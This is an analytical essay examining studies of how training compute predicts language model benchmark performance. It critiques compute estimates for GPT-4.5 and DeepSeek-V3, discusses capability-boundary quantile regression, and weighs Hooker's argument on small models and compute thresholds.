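The models date from October 2022 to March 2025. Most come from the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Mertens and colleagues took scores and parameter counts from it, looked up training token counts in developers' publications, and calculated compute as 6ND. TIGER Labs, which created MMLU-Pro, supplied scores for another 87 models, including closed ones. For 16 models, the parameter and token counts are estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai.

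The 809 models come from far fewer training runs. The dataset has token counts for 211 base models, which appear on the leaderboard in 770 versions. A fine-tuned version generally inherits the token count of its base, so many entries share nearly the same compute figure and differ only in their scores.

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. These models reason at length before answering, and the data don't record how much compute that takes. With these models included, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. The omission matters more now than it did in March 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the training methods behind reasoning models cut the initial training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. GPT-5 probably used less training compute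 than GPT-4.5 and still beat it at coding and search.

The regression first corrects each score for guessing, giving a share y between 0 and 1, and then takes log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta\log_{10}C + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

C is training compute, and β is the slope per tenfold increase in compute. The period effect δ measures how much better models released in period t perform at equal compute. The three periods end in September 2023, June 2024 and March 2025, and the first is the baseline. The developer effect ν measures the same difference for models from company j. Ten major developers each have their own effect, and the rest are grouped as small, medium or large. The residual ε is the model effect.

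Across all 809 models, β is 0.789, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.192.

Mertens and colleagues convert the other effects into compute multipliers. If later models score δ higher at equal compute, an early model would need M times as much compute to catch up, where β log₁₀ M = δ. Hence

$$M = 10^{\delta/\beta}.$$

For the last period, δ is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5. Shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 therefore improved models as much as using about 7.5 times the compute would have.

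M is quite sensitive to the slope, which is in the denominator of the exponent. If the slope were one standard error lower, M would be 14 instead of 7.5, and if it were one standard error higher, M would be 5. The effect for the middle period is 0.702, slightly larger than for the last, which oddly puts all the estimated progress before mid-2024. Progress probably didn't stop then, and the period effects may partly reflect which models people chose to upload.

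By the same formula, Microsoft's compute is 61 times as effective as that of small developers, while DeepSeek's is only 2.3 times as effective. Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same company. After allowing for developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th.

### What the 80–90% measures

Compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across the 809 models, and 45% among the 122 models from major developers. These figures come from a Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could enter the regression. In the full sample, 47% of the variation is specific to individual models.

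The 80–90% figure comes from a different calculation, which splits a single top model's performance into components. Compute accounts for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period with a corrected score of 30.2%. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last period with 84.6%, the share is 88%. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the research group, presents 80–90% as the share that scale alone explains.

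Such a share depends on where one starts counting compute. Starting at about 10^18 FLOP, presumably close to the smallest training run in the data, reproduces the published percentages. Starting at 10^22 FLOP would give 52% for Llama 2 70B and 81% for GPT-4.5 with the same coefficients.

Comparing two models avoids this problem, because the starting point cancels out. Mertens and colleagues make two such comparisons, one between the top models and one between the smallest major-developer models to reach a corrected score of 15%. The table gives the contributions in log-odds, and they may not add up exactly because of rounding.

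| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effect | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the paper's data, GPT-4.5 used 10^27.6 FLOP and Llama 2 70B used 10^23.9, a gap of 3.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 5,000. Multiplying 3.7 by the slope of 0.789 gives a gain from compute of 2.9, which is more than the entire improvement. The model effect of −1.3 accounts for the difference. Relative to other models from their own companies and periods, GPT-4.5 performed much worse for its compute than Llama 2 70B did.

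Compute can have a large share even if each unit brings a low return, because its contribution is the slope multiplied by the number of tenfold increases, and 3.7 tenfold increases is a lot. With half the slope, compute would still have contributed almost 1.5 log-odds, twice as much as shared progress. Mertens and colleagues could therefore be right that compute drives the frontier even if returns there were poor and falling.

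The second comparison starts with Google's Flan-UL2, which scored 16.6% with 10^23.1 FLOP, and ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which scored 18.0% with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction in compute. Including small developers increases the reduction to nearly 8,000-fold.

But the 50-fold figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model from which Minitron was made. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia removed parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and then trained what remained to imitate the original. This retraining took 94 billion tokens, which for a 4.2-billion-parameter model comes to 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, matching the figure in the MIT data. The original model had already trained on 8 trillion tokens, using about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting that run, Minitron needed six times as much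 compute as Flan-UL2.

Nvidia also used the larger model for other things, so it would be unfair to count its whole training run against Minitron. Muralidharan and colleagues put the saving at a factor of 1.8 for the full family of three models. The 50-fold figure is a reasonable measure of the compute a company needs for one more small model when it already has a big one. It is a much poorer guide to the compute a newcomer would need to reach the same score from scratch.

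### Different slopes for small and large models

In the appendix table, Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models from major developers at the median training compute and fit the regression to each half.

| Sample | Models | Slope per tenfold (log-odds) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.789 | 0.192 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.142 |
| Major developers, below median compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.240 |
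| Major developers, above median compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.116 |

Ten times the compute triples the odds of a right answer in the lower half and multiplies them by 1.6 in the upper half. A model at 50% would rise to 75% with the lower-half slope and to 61% with the upper-half slope. Both slopes are in log-odds, so the ordinary flattening of accuracy near 100% doesn't explain the difference.

The two slopes differ by 0.63. If the halves were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

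$$\sqrt{0.240^2 + 0.116^2} \approx 0.27,$$

so the gap is about 2.4 standard errors. With plenty of developers in each half, equal true slopes would produce a gap this wide about 2% of the time.

There are few developers, though. The published standard errors allow for models from the same company resembling each other, so the effective amount of evidence depends on the number of companies. The lower half has seven, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no models there, and the upper half has ten. Allowing for such small numbers raises the probability that chance alone would produce the gap from 2% to around 4–6%. Standard errors of this kind also tend to be too small when there are few groups. If the true errors are a third larger than those published, that probability rises above 10%. Several companies also appear in both halves, so the two estimates aren't independent. The table is decent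 evidence that the slope is lower for large models, but weak evidence about how much lower.

Compute's estimated contribution at the frontier depends considerably on which slope is used. Over the 3.7 tenfold increases in compute between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, compute contributes 2.9 log-odds with the pooled slope and 1.7 with the upper-half slope. With the other upper-half coefficients, shared progress contributes 0.8 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.7, which leaves a model effect of −0.7. The upper-half figures assume that the upper-half line holds over the whole distance. Compute would then still be the largest contributor, but it would no longer explain the entire gain.

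Estimated shared progress also differs greatly between the two halves. The conversion formula gives a multiplier of 10^(0.799/0.467), or about 51, for large models and only 1.7 for small ones. When the return to compute is low, matching any other advantage takes more compute. If the upper-half slope is right, better methods mattered more at the frontier than the 7.5-fold figure suggests.

### How much compute GPT-4.5 used

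The slope depends on accurate compute figures, and the figure for GPT-4.5 looks far too high. At 10^27.6, or 4 × 10^27 FLOP, it is about four times Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which was released a year and a half later. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, some people suggested that xAI had completed a training run of 10^27 FLOP, which would have made it the only company to do so, but other estimates were closer to 10^26.

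The hardware is also evidence against the high figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of its maximum, the run took between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, reaching 4 × 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 chips would have taken more than three years.

Other estimates are also lower. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4.5* relays estimates that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently estimated from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that this method misses known compute figures by a factor of 2.2 on average. An estimate derived from scores is also a poor basis for measuring how scores depend on compute.

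The next table shows how much of the 2.5 log-odds gain compute would explain under each estimate.

| Basis of the GPT-4.5 estimate | Compute (FLOP) | Tenfolds above Llama 2 70B | Contribution at slope 0.789 | Contribution at slope 0.467 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4.0 × 10^27 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Chips and duration, high | 5.7 × 10^26 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
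| Chips and duration, low | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The lower entries in the last column are probably too small, because correcting the compute of the largest models would also steepen the slope. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, it would no longer look inefficient. The pooled line would put it about half a log-odds unit above expectation for an OpenAI model of its period, whereas the MIT figure puts it half a unit below.

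The high figure comes from the *Models Table* on LifeArchitect.ai, which lists GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters. With 6ND, 4 × 10^27 FLOP then implies roughly 120 trillion training tokens. The table counts all of a model's parameters, but the N in 6ND should count only those active on a given token. The two counts differ for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks and leave most parameters unused.

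DeepSeek-V3 shows how large this error can be. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion of them active. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, lists 14.8 trillion tokens for the initial training and 2.788 million chip-hours for the whole process. Training compute calculated from the active parameters is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The MIT dataset lists 10^25.8, which matches a calculation from the total parameters and is 18 times too high. To do that much computation in the reported chip-hours, each chip would have to run at about three times its maximum speed, even in its fast 8-bit mode. This overcount may be why DeepSeek ranks as the least efficient of the ten major developers.

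### How errors in compute flatten a slope

Random errors in compute don't cancel out in a regression. They spread the models along the horizontal axis without moving them up or down, so the fitted line becomes flatter. If the errors are unrelated to true compute, then on average

$$\text{fitted slope} = \text{true slope} \times \frac{V}{V + E},$$

where V is the variance of true log compute and E is the variance of the errors. With developer and period effects in the regression, V includes only the differences in compute that those effects don't already account for.

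Suppose that true compute in the upper half has a standard deviation of 0.6 orders of magnitude, and that the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, a factor of about three. V is then 0.36 and E is 0.25, so the fitted slope is 59% of the true one. A true slope of 0.79 would appear as 0.47. These numbers are hypothetical, but the errors for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.5 are much larger than a factor of three.

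Overstating the compute of the largest models has a similar effect, because it spreads the same rise in scores over a wider range of compute. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, scores rose by 2.5 log-odds from all causes combined. That is 0.69 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute if the two models are 3.7 orders of magnitude apart, and 1.06 if they are 2.4 apart.

These errors can explain the gap between the two halves only if they are worse in the upper half, which they probably are. Most small open models have published parameter and token counts. The 16 models with outside estimates are mostly large closed ones and could make up as much as a quarter of the upper half. Alan D. Thompson (2026), who made those estimates and is not the Neil Thompson of the MIT study, calls them best-informed centrepoints. An entry of 2 trillion parameters means roughly 1 to 3 trillion, and the token count may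 add further uncertainty.

The errors also vary from model to model. Thompson (2023), in *GPT-4*, lists 1.76 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, which imply eight times the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for that model. Thompson's figures for GPT-4o imply 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat less than Epoch AI's 3.8 × 10^25. Thompson's figures therefore imply that OpenAI cut training compute by a factor of seven between the two models, while Epoch AI's imply that OpenAI nearly doubled it. Thompson cites Grok-3 as a success because an estimate of 3 trillion parameters matched what xAI's chief executive later disclosed, but the model list on the *Models Table* page still gives Grok-3 as 928 billion.

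The errors aren't purely random, so their effect is harder to predict. Thompson partly infers a model's size from jumps in its benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro. A model that scores surprisingly well may get a higher compute estimate, which moves it closer to the relationship Thompson already expected. Depending on that expectation, this could hide a real bend in the curve or create a false one.

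### The ceiling and the developer effects

Errors in MMLU-Pro's answer key could also lower the upper slope, because log-odds don't correct for them. If 5% of the answers in the key were wrong, correcting for them would raise the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 from 2.5 to 2.9 log-odds, or by about 0.1 per tenfold increase in compute. Most models in the upper half score well below GPT-4.5, so the errors would affect them less. Key errors could probably explain only a small part of the 0.63 gap.

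The developer effects are harder to separate from scale. The regression fits a separate starting level for each company and estimates the slope from differences in compute within companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have only large models in this dataset, so if their models do well because they are large, the regression can attribute some of their performance to the company. Part of OpenAI's 0.7 log-odds advantage over Meta in the upper half may therefore be due to scale. That advantage is as large as the gain from 1.5 orders of magnitude more compute at the upper-half slope.

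Dropping the developer effects would create the opposite problem, since companies that can afford the most compute may also hire the best researchers and buy the best data. The regression would then attribute the gains from better researchers and data to compute. More models of different sizes from each company would help, but the upper half averages only about six per company, and its developer effects are unstable. Nvidia is the most efficient developer among all 122 models but the least efficient in the upper half, by at least two log-odds. Taken literally, the upper-half estimates would make Meta's compute about 20,000 times as effective as Nvidia's.

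### Whether the slope itself falls

Returns may also really diminish, even in log-odds. If they do, the slope should have fallen between 2022 and 2025, as the largest models became much larger. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed and found no significant difference. Their estimate was 0.642 in the first period, 0.128 higher in the second and 0.160 higher in the third. This slight rise is mild evidence against a general decline, but the standard error for the third period's change is 0.193, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate fall to a large rise. The test also uses all 809 models, most of them far from the frontier, so it could easily miss a decline that affects only the largest.

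The log-odds transformation is symmetric around 50%. Mertens and colleagues also tried two asymmetric versions, which raise the score to the power 0.7 or 1.2 before calculating the odds, and got very similar results for the whole sample. The variance shares and developer effects also changed little when they replaced the three periods with quarters or a smooth trend. The pooled findings are therefore unlikely to depend on one choice of formula, but these checks don't address the split between small and large models.

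On MATH Level 5, the set of competition problems, the pattern was broadly the same across 785 models. Compute's share of frontier performance fell from 75% to 73%, whereas it had risen on MMLU-Pro. Shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of model efficiency grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Some companies may have put special effort into mathematics. The scores are also less comparable, because some models were given four worked examples before each question and others were given none.

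Removing the 16 models with estimated figures seems the most relevant check, and Mertens and colleagues report that scale was still the dominant source of frontier progress without them. But this removes GPT-4.5, which leaves DeepSeek-V3, whose compute is overcounted 18-fold, as the best model in the last period. The paper attributes 1.5 of the log-odds gained since Llama 2 70B to compute. With the correct compute and the same slope, the contribution is about 0.5, less than the 0.7 from shared progress. The paper also misstates the total gain for this comparison as 2.5 log-odds, when its components add up to 1.2 and the scores imply 1.8.

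Errors in compute therefore look like the best single explanation for much of the low upper slope. They are demonstrably large, affect the largest models most, and mostly lower the measured slope. The slope may still really decline by perhaps a few tenths of a log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, which a sample of 61 models can't distinguish from zero. Mertens and colleagues have published their data and code, so others can rerun the split with active parameters and without the 16 estimated models.

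Even a corrected regression would describe the average model at each level of compute, after adjusting for developer and period. That average includes failed experiments and models tuned for something other than exams. Methods that use only the best scores at each level of compute could find a different slope in the same data.

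## The best score reachable at each level of compute

Average scores can fall while the best scores rise. If fifty careless developers and two skilled ones fine-tune a popular new model, its typical version may score worse than older models while its best version scores much better. A developer planning a training run mostly wants to know what skilled developers could achieve with a given compute budget. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They define the "capability boundary" as the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given level of training compute.

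The boundary can have a different slope from the average that Mertens and colleagues measured, because models differ in their post-training, the further training that turns a raw base model into a usable one. On MMLU-Pro, raw base models already score close to the boundary. On MATH Level 5 and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, they score far below it, so the average on these tests depends heavily on how many of the models were post-trained well. A raw base model trained with more compute also quite often scores lower than one trained with less.

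### Estimating the top without trusting the record

The best score at each level of compute tends to rise with the number of models tried at that level. If scores at some level follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, the best of 10 models will on average be about 8 points above the mean, and the best of 200 about 14 points above. In practice, the number of models varies widely. For the first three months of 2025, the data contain 197 models built on Llama 3-8B and only 10 built on Llama 2-70B.

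A record score can also be faked or due to chance. Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best model built on the same base model scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but they note that a real improvement usually appears in several independent models.

They therefore use quantile regression, which fits a curve so that a chosen share of the data lies below it. Ordinary regression penalises a miss equally in both directions. Quantile regression uses a lopsided penalty, called the pinball loss. If r is a model's score minus the height of the curve, the penalty for a 0.98 quantile is

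$$\rho(r) = \max(0.98\,r,\; -0.02\,r).$$

The penalty for a model ten points above the curve is 49 times the penalty for a model ten points below it. With 100 models at the same compute, raising the curve by one point reduces the total penalty by 0.98 for each model above it and increases it by 0.02 for each model below. If three models are above, the reduction is 2.94 and the increase is 1.94, so the curve should rise. If only one is above, the curve should fall. The reduction and increase are equal when two models are above and 98 are below. Zhang and colleagues round off the corner of the penalty function at zero to make the fitting easier.

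The curve itself is a logistic curve with a free floor and ceiling:

$$q(C) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a + b\log_{10} C)}}$$

The curve's floor is y₀ and its ceiling is y₀ + L, which can't exceed 100%. Both are fitted to the data, so the floor can account for guessing and the ceiling can allow for faulty answer keys. But fitting the ceiling also makes the curve less informative about diminishing returns. If scores flatten at the highest compute in the data, the fit doesn't show whether the cause is the test, the models or a shortage of good post-training. Because b can't be negative, the curve never falls, so some of the smoothness of the results comes from the method.

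### Four curves on six benchmarks

The data cover about 5,000 existing models and another 2,400 that Zhang and colleagues evaluated themselves. The models were released between 2022 and March 2026, and nearly all have downloadable weights. Most of the 5,000 come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, as does most of the MIT data. As in the MIT data, a fine-tuned model is given the compute figure of its base model, which covers only pretraining.

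The boundary fitted to all periods together gives these scores at 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than Llama 2-70B used:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | A mixture of hard reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% |
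| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

In the MIT data, Llama 2-70B scored about 37% on MMLU-Pro before any correction for guessing. That is 19 points below the boundary at almost the same compute, so the table shows the scores that good later methods can reach with a given amount of compute, which are higher than the scores models usually reach.

To see whether compute predicts the boundary, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted curves to one period and tested them on the next, over the range of compute the two periods shared. The four candidates were a constant that ignores compute, a staircase with a separate level for each band of compute, a flexible rising curve called an I-spline, and the logistic curve. Coverage error, in the last column, is the difference between the actual share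 of models at or below the curve and the intended 98%.

| Curve | Pinball loss, same period (thousandths) | Pinball loss, next period (thousandths) | Coverage error, next period (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.35 | 6.23 | 3.6 |
| Staircase | 4.01 | 5.00 | 2.8 |
| I-spline | 4.00 | 4.92 | 2.4 |
| Logistic | 4.08 | 4.93 | 2.2 |

Knowing a model's compute lowers the loss in the next period by 21%. The shape of the curve hardly matters, since even the staircase's loss is within 1.5% of the logistic curve's. The logistic curve is a reasonable choice because it is simple and has the smallest coverage error. However, the comparison is much better evidence that the boundary rises with compute than that it flattens in any particular way.

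### How well the boundary held for later models

On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, coverage stayed within two percentage points of the target in every test. Two points is a wide margin, because only 2% of new models were meant to beat the boundary. An error of −2 points means that twice as many did, and an error of +2 points means that none did, which would also be true of a useless boundary drawn at 100%. However, the pinball loss, which penalises a curve for being too high, was also stable on these four benchmarks. The boundary therefore seems to have held, but only from one period to the next, over less than a year in all.

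MATH Level 5 was the main exception. More new models than expected exceeded the old boundary, especially between the first two periods, and the same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval. The boundaries' errors were concentrated at middle and high compute. When Zhang and colleagues tested the 2,400 additional models, the leaderboard boundaries stayed above nearly all the best scores on the other benchmarks, but MATH Level 5 was again an exception. Its boundary had risen mainly at high compute, with little sign of a general rise at lower compute.

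Leaked questions could explain some of this, since the MATH problems and their solutions have been public for years. Zhang and colleagues looked for leakage in a different mathematics test, the 2025 AIME competition, by comparing each model's AIME score with its score on MATH-500, a set of problems that predates all the models. Among 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, those released after the competition did slightly better on the AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). This makes large-scale leakage of the AIME questions less likely. The comparison can't rule out leakage of MATH itself, because there are no models from before its release to compare with.

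### Why 13-billion-parameter models improved so much

A second analysis by Zhang and colleagues seems to contradict the finding that the boundary on MATH Level 5 rose mainly at high compute. They modelled the log-odds of the boundary as a function of release date and log parameter count, letting the effect of size differ between an early and a late period. For models with 13 billion parameters, which they treat as small, the fitted boundary rose from 3% at the earliest release date to 94% at the latest.

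| Benchmark | Boundary at 13B, earliest | Boundary at 13B, latest | Size effect, early | Size effect, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 0.00 | 0.47 |

A small model can use a large amount of training compute if it trains on enough tokens. At the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, about 20 tokens per parameter, training a 13-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI found that the ratio in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that by August 2025 recent models used about 20 times the recommended ratio. At that higher ratio, the same model takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Microsoft's Phi-3 medium used about the same amount, with 14 billion parameters and 4.8 trillion tokens according to Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026). Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes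 10^24 FLOP, more than Llama 2-70B used.

The two findings about mathematics are therefore compatible. A recent 13-billion-parameter model can be small in parameter count but still use a fairly large amount of compute. The comparisons also cover different periods, since the jump from 3% to 94% spans the full period of the data.

Zhang and colleagues didn't separate the effect of extra data from that of better methods, so it is harder to say whether the data caused the improvement. Their numbers do allow a rough check. On MMLU-Pro, the latest boundary for 13-billion-parameter models is 52%, a little below the 56% that the compute curve gives at 10^24 FLOP. More training data could account for that score without any improvement in methods. On MATH Level 5, the compute curve gives only 54% at 10^24 FLOP, and the 13-billion-parameter boundary is 40 points higher. Some of these models may have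 used more than 10^24 FLOP, and the size analysis includes newer models than the leaderboard had. But returns to data would have to be extraordinarily steep to close a gap of 2.6 log-odds, so better post-training is the more likely explanation for most of it.

Post-training alone can bring a small model close to a much larger one on some benchmarks. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sina Weibo model built from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an existing base model with 3 billion parameters. The model was trained on worked solutions from stronger models, then with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME. On a set of 400 olympiad-level problems it scored 76.4%, against 78.3% for DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. It still trailed larger models on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

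None of that improvement came from additional pretraining of the base model, so a chart like Zhang's would show it as a rise at constant compute. The chart would also leave out the compute used for the stronger models whose solutions VibeThinker copied, much as the MIT figures left out the compute used for Minitron's parent model. Small models can now do very hard mathematics partly because larger models solved such problems first.

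The same kind of training may explain why the mathematics boundary moved mostly at high compute. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares ordinary training on instructions and answers with training on written-out reasoning. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning beat a 14-billion-parameter model trained the ordinary way. Small models trained only on mathematical reasoning did much worse on general tasks, and models with 14 billion parameters had only partly caught up. If a method needs a reasonably capable base model to work well, it will raise the best scores at high compute but not at low compute. The curve then gets steeper, even though the return to compute under the old method hasn't changed.

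### What the size effects mean

Zhang and colleagues conclude from scores in percentage points that larger models keep their advantage on MMLU-Pro, while small ones have nearly caught up on MATH Level 5. In log-odds, the late size effect is larger on MATH Level 5 (0.76) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47), because a small gap in percentage points can be a large gap in log-odds when scores are near 100%.

The paper doesn't state which logarithm it uses for model size, so the numbers are hard to convert exactly. It writes base-ten logarithms explicitly elsewhere, which suggests natural logarithms here. With natural logarithms, going from 13 to 130 billion parameters would raise the boundary from 94% to 99% on MATH Level 5 and from 52% to 76% on MMLU-Pro. With base-ten logarithms, the boundary would rise to 97% and 63%. In both cases, the increase in size adds far more points on MMLU-Pro but removes a larger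 share of the remaining errors on MATH Level 5.

On MMLU-Pro, a tenfold increase in model size adds either 0.47 or 1.08 to the log-odds, depending on how the logarithm is read. This uncertainty matters for the question of diminishing returns because the MIT regression found slopes of 0.467 for large models and 1.096 for small ones, so the size effect could support either slope. The MIT slopes are for compute rather than parameters, but the figures should be roughly comparable if a developer trains models of different sizes on the same number of tokens, since ten times the parameters then requires ten times the compute.

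Both size effects were larger in the late period than in the early one, though we would expect the opposite if size were ceasing to matter. The increase on MMLU-Pro is probably a floor effect, because the early boundary of 15% is barely above the 10% that guessing gives, which left little room for size to make a difference. Guessing can't explain the increase on MATH Level 5, where answers are not multiple-choice. Larger models may have received better post-training in the late period. The published table gives no standard errors, so the increase is at most suggestive.

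Other studies make a real difference between knowledge and reasoning more plausible. For *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute, varying the split between model size and data at each level. The best split for factual questions had more parameters, and the best split for programming had more data. Some of this depended on how much of the training text was relevant to each skill, but factual questions still needed the bigger model when the proportions were equal. The highest level of compute was only 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so the result may not carry over to current models. If it does, the return to a tenfold increase in compute depends on how the developer divides it between model size and data, and the industry's shift towards small models trained on a lot of data should have helped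 programming more than factual recall.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found a similar pattern with 1,400 questions about facts of increasing obscurity, such as the founding year of a minor institution. A model can't work out such facts and has to store them, and earlier research suggests that each parameter can store two to four bits. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size. Li explains this as the sum of S-shaped curves, one for each level of obscurity, with each curve starting to rise as the previous one flattens. A test with a wide enough range of difficulty can therefore show constant returns even though scores at each level of difficulty plateau.

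Li also checked whether newer models know more facts than older ones of the same size. If factual recall had improved as fast as reasoning reportedly has, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by 1.3 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. Since newer models have seen far more data per parameter, this result is some evidence against explaining the MMLU-Pro gains by data alone. Those gains would have to come from more common facts or from the reasoning that MMLU-Pro also requires.

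*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that extra parameters kept improving recall, while the benefit from reasoning grew mainly between 1 and 8 billion parameters and little beyond that. The paper measured this benefit in percentage points, so a ceiling on scores may have exaggerated the slowdown.

### Hooker's argument that size matters less

The size analysis was partly a response to the computer scientist Sara Hooker. Her *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and performance had become too unstable for laws that single out models above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Her *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) extends the argument to the industry's strategy. It argues that small models now routinely beat much larger ones, and that most of the progress comes from techniques that add little training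 compute, such as distillation and instruction tuning. It also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that the results for actual tasks are "murky or inconsistent" (quoted in Dubach, *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*).

Hooker's best-known examples are Llama 3-8B, which beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. They are good evidence that parameter count is a poor guide to quality, but weaker evidence about compute. Llama 3-8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion, so Falcon had over 22 times the parameters but used only about five times the compute. Leading developers had also stopped making their models bigger. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that frontier models at the end of 2024 were about a tenth the size of GPT-4, even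 though they were better.

Hooker also plotted the models above 13 billion parameters that scored below the best smaller model, and found that their number grew over time. Zhang and colleagues repeated this for each benchmark, using the best score that any small model had achieved so far. That record cannot fall, and it tends to rise as people submit more small models, so the number of large models below it can grow even if the return to size is constant. Comparing the best small models with the best large ones would be fairer and closer to what the size effects measure.

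Even with the original method, the result depends on the test. Small models overtook large ones much more often on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro or GPQA. Hooker's plots used an older version of the leaderboard, whose tests had saturated while it was still in use. By then, extra compute raised scores little or not at all, except on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to tests that were too old or had leaked.

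Their results support Hooker on mathematics, where post-training greatly raised scores at a given level of compute, and on the irregular scores of base models. They contradict the broader claim that compute has become a poor predictor of performance. On four of six benchmarks, a curve based on compute alone predicted the best scores of the following months fairly well, and larger models kept a clear lead on tests that require knowledge. Hooker's objection to fixed legal compute thresholds still stands, because a model just under a threshold can be far better at mathematics than a model trained with the same compute two years earlier.

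### Few models at the top

The boundary is least certain at high compute. The largest base models with at least ten versions in the leaderboard data have 70 to 72 billion parameters. Llama 3.1-70B had 14 versions in late 2024, so its top 2% is about a quarter of one model. Fine-tuning a model of this size is also expensive, so fewer people try, and their best results may fall well short of what the base model could do. That shortfall would make the boundary bend at the top even if the return to compute were constant.

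Llama 3.1-70B used about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 9.4 × 10^26, over a hundred times as much. Zhang and colleagues chose to test their curves only within the range of compute they had observed, and a curve with a free ceiling would be especially unreliable beyond that range. They did fit separate curves to leading closed models with known or estimated compute. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME did not. Some of those models were probably close to the ceiling, and others had gained from compute spent after pretraining, which the compute figures exclude. LifeArchitect.ai, the source of the doubtful GPT-4.5 estimate, was also a source for these models.

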